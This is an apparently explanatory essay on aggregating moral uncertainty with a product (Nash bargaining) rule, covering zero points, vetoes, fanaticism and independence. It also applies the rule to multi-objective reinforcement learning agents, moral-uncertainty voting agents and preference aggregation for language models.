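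Moore and colleagues therefore had good reason to run a second set of scenarios, with benefits ranging from 1 to 101. The rules disagree in about 17% of such cases, compared with 0.8% of the first kind, and people again tended to choose the product's option. They also preferred it to the option chosen by a rule that considers only the worst-off group. A rule that adds up the benefits and subtracts a penalty for inequality is harder to rule out. At two moderate settings of the penalty, it chose the same option as the product in every scenario that Moore and colleagues used to compare them.

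Moore and colleagues knew of only one earlier experiment on how people respond to both rules, published by Ken Binmore and others in 1993. Its participants were harder to push towards the sum's answer than towards the product's.

These judgments are good evidence that many Americans don't think of a compromise between groups as whatever produces the largest total. The wording may have contributed, since people asked about the best compromise are inclined to look for something every group could accept. They might have answered differently if asked about the best policy.

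The experiment can't show whether people would break the independence axiom. The result of every proposal was certain, so the ex ante and ex post products always agreed. A rule that adds the logarithms of the benefits in each final result would also have led to the same choices, and that rule satisfies the axiom. Participants never had to choose between splitting a benefit and drawing lots for it, the case in which Greaves and Cotton-Barratt think the product rule conflicts with intuition.

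The groups in the scenarios also consisted of people, who would wait longer or pay more if they lost out. Moore and colleagues suggest using the same method to study conflicts within one person, such as that of a diner who wants a burger but worries about animal welfare. They note that the mathematics would be the same but the assumptions might differ. Participants in a survey about patients can assume that the losing side has a complaint, whereas it is disputed whether any of James's views would have one if it lost.

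## Where each view's zero point lies, and what depends on it

In the health-department survey, every proposal improved on the service patients already had, so participants could measure benefits relative to that service. James has no such obvious starting level for his moral views, and the level he picks can change what he should do.

A zero point does the work in a product that an exchange rate does in a sum. Near any given option, a small rise in a view's expected score $u_i$ adds

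$$\frac{p_i}{u_i - d_i}$$

times that rise to the logarithm of the product. A unit of good on a view therefore counts for less the further the option already is above the view's zero point. Suppose James has equal credence in two views, and an option is 10 units above the zero point on each. A unit then counts equally on both. If he decides that one view's zero point is really 90 units lower, a unit on that view counts only a tenth as much as a unit on the other. James may have refused to name an exchange rate, but his zero points imply one.

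### The candidates

When people bargain, the zero point is a matter of fact, namely what each of them would get if the talks failed. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out that moral views bargain only metaphorically, so there is no obvious fact of this kind. They suggest choosing zero points that make the rule give satisfactory answers, and they mention several:

- The worst available result: each view's lowest score among the options.
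- The random dictator: each view's expected score from a lottery in which one view, with a chance equal to its credence, decides everything.
- A level that doesn't depend on the options, such as the result of doing nothing.

Kaczmarek and colleagues propose another candidate, which is each view's score if every view spent its own share of the budget.

An example from Greaves and Cotton-Barratt shows how much the choice of zero point matters. Abdullah runs a grant programme and is torn between a utilitarian view that counts all sentient animals and one that counts only humans. He has four applications. Cash transfers to poor communities score 10 on both views. Leaflets promoting veganism score 20 on the all-species view and 0 on the humans-only view. Eradicating a local disease that mostly affects people but also harms some animals scores 15 and 9 respectively. Migraine research that would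 inject rats with an enormous number of randomly chosen chemicals scores −50 and 0.

Suppose that Abdullah has equal credence in the two views and that funding nothing scores 0 on both. With equal weights, the exponents don't affect the ranking, so the table leaves them out.

| Zero points (all-species, humans-only) | Cash transfers | Leaflets | Disease eradication | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
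| Worst of all four applications (−50, 0) | 600 | 0 | 585 | Cash transfers |
| Worst of the three without the rat research (10, 0) | 0 | 0 | 45 | Disease eradication |
| Funding nothing (0, 0) | 100 | 0 | 135 | Disease eradication |
| Random dictator (15, 5) | Below zero | Below zero | 0 | A lottery: 7/9 disease eradication, 2/9 leaflets |

Abdullah would never fund the rat research, but having it among the applications changes his choice. It lowers the all-species view's zero point to −50. Measured from there, the other three applications score 60, 70 and 65, so they look almost equally good for animals. The choice between cash transfers and disease eradication then depends on the humans-only view.

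Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's remedy is to take the worst result only among options that aren't dominated, meaning that no other option is at least as good on every view and better on at least one. This excludes the rat research, but the remedy is fragile. If the research scored 10.1 for humans instead of 0, slightly more than the cash transfers, nothing would dominate it. The zero point would fall to −50 again, and Abdullah would go back to cash transfers.

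He could avoid this by fixing each view's zero point permanently, for instance at a world that contains nothing that view values. But satisfaction would then include all the good that already exists. *Should we Maximize the Geometric Expectation?* describes two consequences. Saving ten lives is a much larger proportional gain if only ten people are left than if there are eight billion others, and someone who gives moral weight to distant aliens might have to study far-off galaxies before deciding what to do on Earth.

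A fixed zero is also hard to find for a view on which only suffering matters. The natural zero is a world without suffering, but that is the best possible result on such a view, so every realistic option has a negative score. One reader of the essay raised negative scores as a problem for multiplying in general, because a negative number raised to a fractional power usually isn't a real number.

### The veto

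An option that leaves a view at its zero point has a product of 0, so even a view with a credence of one in a million can rule it out.

This veto is harmless when James can divide his budget. Such a view gets 10 cents out of 100,000 dollars, a loss he can ignore. A lottery also works, since a one-in-a-million chance of the view's preferred option is enough to raise its score above zero.

The veto matters when he can neither split nor randomize. Suppose one option gives a satisfaction of 100 on a view he is almost certain of and 0 on a view with a credence of one in a million. Another option gives 1 on both. The product is 0 for the first option and 1 for the second, so he has to choose the second and give up 99% of the satisfaction he could have had on the view he is almost certain of. If the zero points are the worst available results, any option that a view ranks last scores 0. With three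 options and three views that each rank a different option last, all the options score 0 and the rule can't choose between them.

For the similar problem of outcomes with zero utility, *Should we Maximize the Geometric Expectation?* suggests replacing each zero with a tiny positive number and comparing the options as that number shrinks towards zero. For moral views, this means choosing the option that leaves the least total credence at zero, and breaking ties by the weighted product over the remaining views. This settles James's choice in favour of the poverty building, because buying it leaves a credence of 0.4 at zero, while buying the animal building leaves 0.6.

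But the one-in-a-million view keeps its veto, because an option that leaves no view at zero still beats one that leaves a view with a millionth of his credence at zero. The repaired rule also violates the continuity axiom, which the ordinary product rule satisfies. For example, the repaired rule ranks options with satisfactions of (1, 1), (100, 0) and (50, 0) in that order. Any gamble between (1, 1) and (50, 0) leaves both views above zero, even if the chance of (1, 1) is only one in a billion, so it beats (100, 0). No gamble between the two is therefore exactly as good as (100, 0).

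A fixed floor removes the veto. If James adds 1 to every satisfaction, the options in the one-in-a-million case score about 101 and 2, and he chooses sensibly. But adding a fixed amount is the same as lowering the zero point, so it also changes how he divides his budget between poverty and animals. If satisfaction is measured in thousands of dollars, a floor of 1 on each view barely moves the 60/40 split, a floor of 100 makes it 80/20, and a floor of 200 sends everything to poverty, as the weighted sum does.

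This happens because a logarithm is almost a straight line over small proportional changes. With large floors, the product rule becomes a weighted sum in which each view's weight is its credence divided by its floor. James would have to decide how large one view's floor should be compared with the other's, which is the exchange rate he was trying to avoid.

He could also bound satisfaction at both ends. If no view can ever fall below 1 or rise above 100, a view with a credence of 0.01 can change the product by a factor of at most $100^{0.01} \approx 1.05$, so it can neither veto an option nor dominate the choice. This distorts nothing if the views themselves have such bounds. If they don't, James has to compress their scores, and the compressed scores will no longer rank gambles the way the views do. He could then turn down a gamble that is better on every view, which violates ex ante Pareto.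 The bounds also have to be tight, and *Should we Maximize the Geometric Expectation?* says that anyone who denies that the world could become more than 100 times better than it is now lacks imagination.

### Tiny credences and enormous stakes

The weighted sum has the opposite problem, because a view in which James has very little credence can determine what he does if enough is at stake on it. Philosophers call this *fanaticism*. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt illustrate it with Heiyau, who is almost sure that insects aren't sentient. About $10^{19}$ insects are alive at any time, roughly a billion times the number of humans. (The manuscript gives a ratio of 11 or 12 orders of magnitude, which is too high.) Their numbers more than make up for her very small credence that they are sentient, so she decides to devote almost all her time, money and energy to them, although she is almost sure that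 the project is worthless.

Now suppose that Heiyau's doubt is moral. She has a credence of 0.01 in a view on which insect suffering counts and 0.99 in a view on which it doesn't. Since the product rule doesn't depend on each view's units, multiplying everything at stake on the insect view by a billion wouldn't change her choice. If she is dividing a budget between insects, which are all that matter on the first view, and a cause that is all that matters on the second, insects get 1% of it.

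The protection doesn't cover factual doubt. In the original example, Heiyau is unsure whether insects are sentient, which is at least partly a question of fact. If she were certain that all sentient creatures count equally, the insects' numbers would dominate her decision as they do under the weighted sum.

Plant (2022), in *Wheeling and dealing*, defends this kind of difference. The paper considers two alternatives to saving one life for certain. The first is a one-in-a-million chance of saving a billion lives. The second is certain to convert someone to a religion which teaches that a conversion is worth as much as saving a billion lives, and you have a credence of one in a million in that religion. Plant thinks that choosing the conversion is a mistake, but that gambling on the billion lives isn't. Everyone agrees that the billion lives would be worth saving, whereas the conversion is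 almost certainly worth nothing.

Even for moral doubt, though, the product rule doesn't always resist fanaticism. Suppose the view with the higher credence, view 1, favours option $a_1$, and the view with the lower credence, view 2, favours $a_2$. The agent can choose either option or any lottery between them. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt show that the rule selects $a_2$ outright when

$$\frac{p_2}{p_1} > \frac{u_1(a_1)-u_1(a_2)}{u_1(a_2)-d_1} \times \frac{u_2(a_2)-d_2}{u_2(a_2)-u_2(a_1)}$$

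The first fraction on the right is the drop in view 1's satisfaction if the agent chooses $a_2$, divided by the satisfaction that remains. If view 1's zero point is very low, this fraction is tiny, so a small credence in view 2 is enough for the agent to choose $a_2$.

For example, let view 1 have a credence of 0.99 and satisfactions of 1001 from $a_1$ and 1000 from $a_2$. View 2 has a credence of 0.01 and satisfactions of 1 and 11. The left side is about 0.0101 and the right side is $\tfrac{1}{1000} \times \tfrac{11}{10} = 0.0011$, so $a_2$ wins. The weighted products are

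$$1001^{0.99} \times 1^{0.01} \approx 934 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 1000^{0.99} \times 11^{0.01} \approx 956$$

Raising view 1's zero point by 999 units would lower its satisfactions from 1001 and 1000 to 2 and 1. The rule would then select $a_1$ outright, by 1.99 to 1.02. With the other numbers unchanged, the agent follows the 1% view whenever view 1's zero point is more than about 109 units below $a_2$.

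Whether this is fanatical depends on what the 1000 units are. If they measure something real, view 1 loses a thousandth of its satisfaction and view 2 gains a great deal, which seems reasonable. Someone who slightly prefers the taste of meat might similarly give it up because of a small credence that eating it is seriously wrong. If the 1000 units only reflect where somebody chose to put the zero, the 1% view determines the choice for no good reason. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt say it is unclear whether real cases meet the condition, because that depends on the zero points.

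They also leave open whether an agent should avoid fanaticism at all. Nick Beckstead has argued that any theory that avoids fanaticism is too timid, because it sometimes rules out trading even a minuscule drop in the probability of success for an arbitrarily large increase in the payoff.

### Views that own shares

A theory can produce proportional splits without using a product. Lloyd's "property rights" theory does this by giving each view's representative a share of the agent's resources equal to the agent's credence in that view. Kaczmarek and colleagues' "moral marketplace", which Plant had sketched earlier, does the same.

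In the simplest case, "Torn Up", Jane is giving away her fortune and is torn between a view that favours deworming pills for distant children and one that favours local soup kitchens. Suppose her credences are 0.6 and 0.4. One representative spends 60% of the money on deworming, the other spends 40% on soup kitchens, and they have nothing to trade. This split follows directly from the ownership rule, so it doesn't depend on how either view measures satisfaction. In Lloyd's earlier case, the risk-averse health view gets its full 60% instead of the smaller share the product rule gave it.

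Trade matters in "Procreation". Here Jane has equal credence in total utilitarianism, on which creating happy people is good, and anti-natalism, on which creating people is gravely wrong. She can fund a fertility programme, a contraception programme or bed nets against malaria. If $f$, $c$ and $m$ are the fractions of her money that go to each, the utilitarian view scores the result

$$10f - 10c + 3m$$

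and the anti-natalist view scores it

$$-10f + 10c + 3m$$

If each representative spends its half on its favourite programme, the two programmes cancel out and both scores are 0. Neither representative can raise its score alone, because it loses 10 points and gains only 3 for each unit of budget it moves from its favourite programme to bed nets. But if both fund bed nets, both scores are 3.

The representatives therefore make a deal, and Kaczmarek and colleagues use the Nash product to decide which one. The zero point is what happens without a deal, which is 0 on both views. The product of the two scores simplifies to

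$$9m^2 - 100(f-c)^2$$

This is highest when all the money goes to bed nets. The exponents are equal because credences have already determined what each representative owns, and Kaczmarek and colleagues don't count them again in the bargaining.

The deal is less simple when credences are unequal. If the utilitarian view has a credence of 0.6, the scores without a deal are 2 and −2. The Nash product of the gains over those scores is highest when about 12% of the money goes to fertility and 88% to bed nets. Plant suggests that a view with 1,000 pounds might not bother to deal with an opposing view that has only one pound. But both would still gain if each moved one pound to a cause they both like.

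Ownership gives a principled reason for choosing the zero point, which Lloyd counts as an advantage over picking whichever one gives good answers. But unused options can still affect the result. Suppose the contraception programme in "Procreation" closes. The anti-natalist representative now has nothing better to fund than bed nets, so half of Jane's money goes to bed nets and half to fertility. The utilitarian representative has no reason to agree to anything else. If the programme reopens, all the money goes to bed nets, even though Jane still gives the programme nothing. Between people, a threat matters because someone could act on it. It is harder to see why a programme that Jane won't fund should determine where her money goes.

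Some choices leave nothing to divide. For these, one version of the marketplace holds a lottery in which each representative's chance of winning equals its view's credence, and the winner decides. In an example from Kaczmarek and colleagues, a flooded mine has 10 giraffes in one shaft and 20 canaries in another. You have equal credence in a view that counts the animals equally and one that counts a canary as a quarter of a giraffe. Blocking one shaft saves every animal in it and drowns every animal in the other, while blocking neither saves 6 giraffes and 12 canaries. The lottery gives the two views expected scores of 15 and 7.5. Blocking neither shaft gives them 18 and 9, so the representatives agree to that before the draw.

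Lloyd settles trades without the Nash product so that his theory can include views that violate the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. He considers only deals that every representative accepts and that no other deal improves on for everyone. Each representative's score for a deal is the fraction of these deals that they rank no higher than it, and Lloyd picks the deal whose lowest score is highest. This method needs only rankings, not utilities. But when a resource is divisible, he has to measure how large each range of deals is, and the result depends on how he measures the resource. Lloyd assumes that some measures are privileged, such as hours rather than the logarithm of hours.

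Both theories conflict with independence. Suppose each of James's views ranks gambles by the expected amount of money that goes to its cause. A 60/40 lottery for the whole budget is then as good on each view as a 60/40 split. If James prefers the split to giving everything to either cause, and is indifferent between prospects that are equally good on every view, he must prefer the lottery to both of its prizes. An expected utility maximizer can't do that, so the conflict comes from proportional splitting itself.

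An agent who uses Kaczmarek and colleagues' version without randomizing could choose the split and refuse the lottery, but only by treating the two options differently even though every view ranks them equally.

Deals about the future also conflict with independence. In Lloyd's example of a resource that may or may not arrive, the division the representatives agree on depends on how likely the resource is to arrive. The scores from the two periods add up, so an agent that satisfied independence would plan the same use of the resource however likely it was to arrive. Lloyd's method doesn't multiply anything, so the product can't be the cause of the conflict here.

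### One choice at a time

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's "small worlds" objection is that the product rule can give different answers depending on whether an agent considers her choices separately or together. Jenny must either kill one person or let two die, and must also give a million dollars either to homeless people or to reducing the risk of human extinction. She has equal credence in a utilitarian view, which slightly favours killing the one and strongly favours reducing extinction risk, and a common-sense view, which strongly opposes killing and slightly favours helping the homeless. The utilitarian and common-sense scores are 10 and −10 for killing and reducing extinction risk, 9 and 9 for letting two die and reducing extinction risk, −9 and −9 for killing and helping the homeless, and −10 and 10 for letting two die and helping the homeless. If Jenny takes the choices one at a time,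 with each view's worst result as its zero point, the product rule's answer is to toss a fair coin for each, and her expected score is 0 on both views. If she takes them together, both zero points are −10, and letting two die while reducing extinction risk has a product of $19 \times 19 = 361$, far above the alternatives, so she scores 9 on both views. Kaczmarek and colleagues answer that an agent's options are the plans she is able to decide on now. Jenny can easily decide on any of the four combinations, so she should consider the two choices together and take the compromise.

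This answer works for Jenny, but it makes the right choice depend on how far ahead a person can plan. If she had learned about the million dollars only after tossing the coin to decide about the killing, it would have been too late for the compromise. Lloyd's theory reduces the problem by letting representatives make deals that cover later choices, though the agent still has to foresee those choices. In Lloyd's example, an agent has 100 units to spend now and 100 later, and two equally credible views each care mainly about a different occasion. Each view scores 750 if the representatives act separately and 1,100 if each gives up its share on the occasion that matters less to it.

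A weighted sum with a fixed exchange rate avoids this problem as long as the choices don't affect each other, because the best overall plan is then the best option in each choice. Kaczmarek and colleagues note that the problem can return if the agent rescales the views' scores for each choice.

### Arbitrary or incoherent

Abdullah's reversal involves no gambles, so it has nothing to do with the independence axiom, but it can still leave him worse off on both views. Suppose he has approved the disease eradication when the rat research arrives, and he uses the worst of all the applications as his zero point. He would now give up 0.1 on each view to switch to cash transfers, because $59.9 \times 9.9 \approx 593$ is more than 585. If the researchers then withdraw their application, he would give up another 0.1 on each view to switch back. He ends up with the grant he started with, but it is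 now worth 14.8 and 8.8 instead of 15 and 9.

An agent whose zero points move with the menu is therefore incoherent, and a defence of independence violations doesn't excuse this kind of incoherence. The same is true of an agent who rescales each view's scores to fit the menu before adding them, and Abdullah's choice would also reverse if he did this. He avoids the reversal if he adds with a fixed exchange rate or multiplies with fixed zero points.

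Fixed zero points can still be arbitrary, but that doesn't make an agent incoherent. The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms don't restrict where an agent's utilities come from, and a weighted sum satisfies them even if someone chose its exchange rate at random. But an agent with arbitrary zero points lacks a reason for its choice. If Abdullah prefers disease eradication to cash transfers only because he counts from 0 instead of −50, he can offer little justification to the applicants he turns down.

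He could act only on comparisons that hold under every zero point he finds reasonable. If those zero points include both 0 and −50 for the all-species view, he would have no ranking between cash transfers and disease eradication, so his preferences would violate completeness.

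## What happens when learning agents are trained on a product of objectives

Researchers have trained some software agents to maximize a product of objectives. These agents learn by trial and error and make thousands of small choices. The objectives are usually the interests of different users, not moral views, but the mathematics is the same.

In *reinforcement learning*, an agent tries out actions and receives a number, called a reward, after each one. It gradually learns a *policy*, or rule for choosing actions, that earns more total reward. Designers with several objectives, such as good delivery service in each district of a city, can give the agent a separate reward for each. Each run, or *episode*, then ends with a total for each objective, and the designers need a function that combines these totals into one score.

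They also have to decide when to apply that function. The ex ante order, called *scalarized expected return*, averages each objective's total over episodes and then combines the averages. The ex post order, called *expected scalarized return*, combines the totals within each episode and then averages the results. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) describes the ex ante order as standard in the field.

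### The same product, two different policies

Kim, Suh and colleagues (2026), in *AETDICE*, give an example in which the order matters. An agent chooses between actions with totals of (9, 1), (4, 4) and (1, 9) on two objectives. With equal weights, the scores are:

| Policy | Weighted sum | Ex ante product | Ex post product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always (9, 1) | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Always (4, 4) | 4 | 4 | 4 |
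| Coin toss between (9, 1) and (1, 9) | 5 | 5 | 3 |

Maximising the ex ante product selects the coin toss, while maximising the ex post product selects (4, 4). Maximising a weighted sum never selects (4, 4), because one of the lopsided actions scores at least 5 whatever the weights are.

Kim and colleagues found the same difference when they trained agents to drive a simulated taxi serving two groups of passengers far apart on a grid. The agent trained on the ex post product consistently served both groups in each episode. The agent trained on the ex ante product served only one group per episode and varied which one. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubted that people would accept this kind of lottery for the whole budget in place of a split.

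Kim and colleagues found something similar with a simulated robot that could earn reward by moving in either of two perpendicular directions. Its satisfaction on each objective grew exponentially with the reward. When they trained it on the ex ante product, it moved in one direction in 67% of episodes and in the other in 33%. A robot trained on an equally weighted sum of the plain rewards moved diagonally.

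Which order is appropriate depends partly on how often the policy will run. *It's a matter of timescale* (Mertens, Alegre and colleagues, 2026) contrasts a company that processes large numbers of videos every day with a patient who undergoes a treatment once. The company can reasonably judge its policy by average results, but the patient cares about a single outcome. If the taxi serves the same two groups every day, both will eventually get about their expected number of rides, so the ex ante policy is less unfair than a single episode suggests. A single draw for James's whole budget would not average out in this way.

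Mertens and colleagues also describe a third option, which applies the combining function to the rewards at every step. With a product, this would be useless for the taxi because each delivery rewards only one group, so every step would score zero.

Kim and colleagues also tried blends of the two orders, with a setting that runs from 0 for ex post to 1 for ex ante. As they raised it, the taxi gradually began to devote whole episodes to one group. But a blend can have the drawbacks of both versions. At a setting of one half, the coin toss in the table ties with (4, 4), so it ranks below a sure (4.5, 4.5). This violates ex ante Pareto, because the coin toss has an expected total of 5 on each objective. The coin toss also ranks above both of its own possible results, which violates independence.

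### Learning to maximize the product in each episode

Fan, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a delivery company whose agent maximizes completed deliveries. Service gets worse in some places, and when the engineers raise the rewards for those places, the agent neglects others. Fan and colleagues instead maximize the expected Nash social welfare of each episode, which is the ex post product with equal weights. They chose the ex post order so that a policy that is unfair in every episode wouldn't count as fair just because it is fair on average.

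This choice makes the best policy harder to compute. Fan and colleagues prove that, unless P equals NP, no efficient algorithm can approximate it arbitrarily well in every case. Their proof treats each step as giving an indivisible item to one of several users, and allocating such items was already known to be hard. The best policy for the ex ante product can be computed efficiently, because lotteries let the agent adjust each user's expected total smoothly.

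A policy that looks only at the current state can also do very badly. In one of the paper's examples, one of $n$ users, chosen at random, first receives a reward of 1. The agent then gives 1 to everyone except a single user of its choice. If it leaves out the user who already has a reward, everyone ends up with 1 and the product is 1. Otherwise, the user it leaves out gets nothing and the product is 0. The state at the time of the choice doesn't show who received the first reward, so an agent without memory succeeds with probability $1/n$. With ten users, its expected score is 0.1, while an agent that remembers the first reward always scores 1.

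Fan and colleagues' algorithm, Welfare Q-Learning, keeps a table with an entry for each action in each state. An entry estimates the future reward for every user separately. The agent also keeps a running total of what each user has received in the current episode. At each step, it does the following:

1. It adds the running totals to the estimated future rewards for each available action and takes the action with the highest product. Occasionally it takes a random action instead, in order to explore.
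2. It observes the rewards and the new state.
3. It finds the action in the new state whose estimated future rewards have the highest product, this time ignoring the running totals.
4. It moves the old entry towards the rewards it has just observed plus the estimates for that next action.
5. It adds the new rewards to the running totals.

(The algorithm also discounts later rewards slightly.)

The third step introduces an error. The estimates assume that the agent will later choose as if nobody had received anything yet, but it will take the running totals into account. So the agent can mispredict its own later choices, which a sophisticated chooser would not do. Kim and colleagues avoid the problem by making the running totals part of the state.

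Fan and colleagues also offer a proof that the estimates always converge, but it has a gap. The proof requires an update to make two nearly identical tables of estimates even more alike, which doesn't always happen. If two actions have estimates close to (9, 1) and (1, 9), a tiny change can reverse which has the higher product, and the updated entry then jumps from one pair of numbers to the other.

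The algorithm nevertheless did well in two simulated environments. In the first, a taxi carried one passenger at a time between several pairs of locations. Fan and colleagues compared Welfare Q-Learning with the weighted sum whose weights gave the best Nash welfare. That sum had the highest average reward but the lowest Nash welfare of all the methods, because no set of weights led the taxi to serve every pair. Welfare Q-Learning had the highest Nash welfare and the second-highest average reward. An agent that switched between objectives every 227 steps achieved nearly the same Nash welfare.

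In the second environment, an agent collected gold, gems and swords on a five-by-five grid. The weighted-sum agent largely neglected swords. When Fan and colleagues raised the reward for a sword from 10 to 50, this agent collected swords and ignored gems. The product agent collected about the same mix at both reward levels, as expected from a rule that doesn't depend on units.

Tuning the weights of a sum could not reproduce the behaviour of the agent trained on Nash welfare. This is more informative than the agent's high Nash welfare score, which is expected given its training. The agent also relied on a convenient zero point. Fan and colleagues considered only policies with no negative totals, and they added a small constant to each total before taking logarithms, which lowers every zero point slightly.

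### Remembering rewards and remembering plans

Kim and colleagues show how past rewards affect the best choice. If the first objective has already received 2 before the agent chooses between (9, 1), (4, 4) and (1, 9), the totals become (11, 1), (6, 4) or (3, 9). Leaving out the exponents, the products are 11, 24 and 27, so the best choice is now (1, 9) instead of (4, 4).

A resolute chooser also needs to know more than its current situation. Alice and Bob have to remember the California job, a possibility that didn't come about, whereas Fan and colleagues' agent has to remember only what its users actually received. If two histories lead to the same state with the same running totals, the agent should act the same way after both, but a resolute chooser might not.

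This difference matters for the independence axiom. The ex post product satisfies the axiom. The agent needs to remember past rewards, but this doesn't violate the axiom, because those rewards count toward users' final totals. Someone who thinks that only what can still happen should affect a choice can therefore accept this kind of memory.

The ex ante product violates independence, but an agent trained on it may not need to remember its plan. Kim and colleagues' training method finds a weight for each objective along with the policy. When the combining function is a sum of logarithms, each weight is 1 divided by that objective's expected total. A resolute chooser acts on these same fixed weights after adopting a plan, and training builds them into the policy.

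In one taxi episode, the first group had already had three rides by the 25th of 50 steps. The ex post agent switched to the second group, while the ex ante agent kept serving the first.

### Nash voting

Ecoffet and Lehman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, trained agents to act on several moral views at once. One of their methods, Nash voting, is named after Nash equilibrium and doesn't multiply satisfactions. In a Nash equilibrium, no party can do better by changing only its own strategy.

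In Nash voting, a separate neural network represents each moral view and starts every episode with the same voting budget. At each step, the networks cast votes for or against the available actions, and larger votes use up more of the budget. The agent multiplies each network's votes by its credence in the corresponding view and takes the action with the highest total. Training rewards each network for results that its own view ranks highly, so the networks learn to compete.

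Ecoffet and Lehman tested this on small grid versions of the trolley problem. In the simplest, the agent can divert a trolley away from $X$ people, but the trolley will then hit one bystander. A utilitarian view scores diverting at −1 and doing nothing at −$X$. A deontological view, which counts only harm the agent causes, scores diverting at −1 and doing nothing at 0.

The credence-weighted sum depends on the units of each view's scores. With equal credences, it diverts the trolley when $X$ is more than 2. Multiplying the deontological scores by 10 represents the same view, but the sum then diverts only when $X$ is more than 11. Nash voting avoids this dependence, but in the simple test it followed whichever view had the higher credence, however many people were on the track. Each network used its whole budget on its top-ranked action because there was no later decision to save it for. When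 an episode contained two trolley problems, the agent became somewhat sensitive to the stakes in the first.

With zero points set at the worst results, the product rule's choice in the simple test would also not depend on the stakes, but the rule would randomize between the two actions instead of always following the likelier view.

The two methods differ more sharply when a compromise is available. In another test, the agent can push a large man in front of the trolley, divert it towards two people, or do nothing. The utilitarian scores are −1, −2 and −$X$, and the deontological scores are −4, −1 and 0. Apart from small artifacts, Nash voting never chose to divert the trolley. With $X$ at 10 and each theory's zero point set at its worst result, the product rule would divert it at any utilitarian credence between 0.25 and about 0.89. The weighted sum, using the scores as given, would divert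 it between about 0.11 and 0.75.

Ecoffet and Lehman's other method, variance voting, scales the views' scores to equal variance and then adds them. It found the compromise, but its choices in the simple test changed when the agent could also trigger a "doomsday" that both views ranked far below everything else. Nash voting was unaffected, but the product rule would be affected if its zero points moved to the worst available result. In that case, with equal credences and 10 people on the track, adding the doomsday option would change the rule's choice from a fair lottery to doing nothing.

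These tests are only suggestive. Ecoffet and Lehman trained one agent for each version of a test, and Nash voting was often unstable.

Ecoffet and Lehman also raise an objection to random choice that applies to the ex ante product. Suppose a view with a credence of 0.1% implies that the internet should be shut down forever, which would be disastrous according to every other view. If nothing else matters under that view, and the zero points are set at the worst results, the product rule gives the shutdown a 0.1% chance. An agent that made a fresh draw at each of 1,000 steps would have a 63% chance of shutting the internet down. Drawing once, before deployment, would keep the risk at 0.1%. They doubt that this would work in practice, since many teams might deploy agents and each change in credences could require another draw.

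### Language models and conflicting preferences

Developers often train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a *reward model* learns to predict which answers they prefer, and the language model learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If people disagree, a single reward model blends their preferences. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that this blending amounts to an implicit rule for aggregating preferences. Systems that use several reward models commonly add the rewards, according to *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* (2025).

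Averaging people's preferences can leave minorities badly served. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues, 2026) reports a controlled test without noise that kept groups with different preferences separate during reward learning. Overall accuracy in matching people's preferences rose from 46.9% to 67.9%, and the gap between the best- and worst-served groups fell from 15.9 to 9.6 percentage points. This is evidence against averaging everyone's preferences, but not for the product in particular, since the method doesn't use one.

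Nash learning from human feedback looks for a Nash equilibrium of a game in which two players propose answers, and it doesn't multiply objectives either (*Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, 2025).

*Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (Blair and Larson, 2025) uses the product to have a language model write a statement on behalf of people who disagree. A separate model represents each person, and the person's satisfaction with a statement is the probability that their model would write it. The method chooses the lottery over statements with the highest product of expected satisfactions, which is the ex ante version of the product.

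This lottery gives groups a guarantee like the one that single views get. Suppose two of five equally weighted people could use their 40% share of the probability to choose statements for themselves, while the other 60% produced nothing of value to them. They could not make one of the two better off than under this lottery without making the other worse off. This follows from the same inequality as the guarantee for single views. If we divide each person's satisfaction under any other lottery by their satisfaction under this one, the five ratios add up to at most 5. If the pair could improve on this lottery with 40% of the probability, then giving their choice all of the probability would make their two ratios alone add up to more than 5.

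Blair and Larson checked this on an artificial example with three choices at each of four steps, which makes 81 possible statements. They measured how much any group could improve its members' satisfactions by using its share of the probability. Under the product, no group could improve them, however polarized the preferences were. Under a policy that maximized the sum, the possible improvement grew very large as polarization increased.

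The number of possible statements grows exponentially with length, so Blair and Larson suggest choosing between longer chunks of text. The guarantee then covers only statements built from those chunks, and the loss in the product has no upper limit. When they need a single statement instead of a lottery, they maximize the satisfaction of the worst-off person. Because their tests with real opinions use that rule, the tests aren't evidence about the product.

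### Untested for exploitation

No one seems to have tested whether a trader could exploit agents trained on a product. The closest evidence comes from Fan and colleagues' taxi experiment, where ignoring the running totals while using the same learned table lowered both Nash welfare and average reward. But the agent didn't face a series of trades, and a lower average doesn't mean that every user did worse.

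Kim and colleagues' three actions could serve as a simple test. An agent that follows the ex ante product tosses the coin. Suppose it gets (9, 1), and a trader then offers to replace this with (4, 4) for a fee of 0.5 on each objective. If the agent recalculates the product, it accepts, because with weights of one half the product is 3.5 for (3.5, 3.5) and 3 for (9, 1). It could have chosen (4, 4) at the start without the fee.

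An agent that maximizes the ex post product would choose (4, 4) immediately. An agent trained on the ex ante product with the trader present would learn a policy for the whole episode, and the best such policy refuses the trader's offer. If the trader appeared only after training, the result would depend on how the agent generalized to an offer it had never seen. Retraining the agent after the coin toss, with (9, 1) as its new starting point, would lead it to accept.
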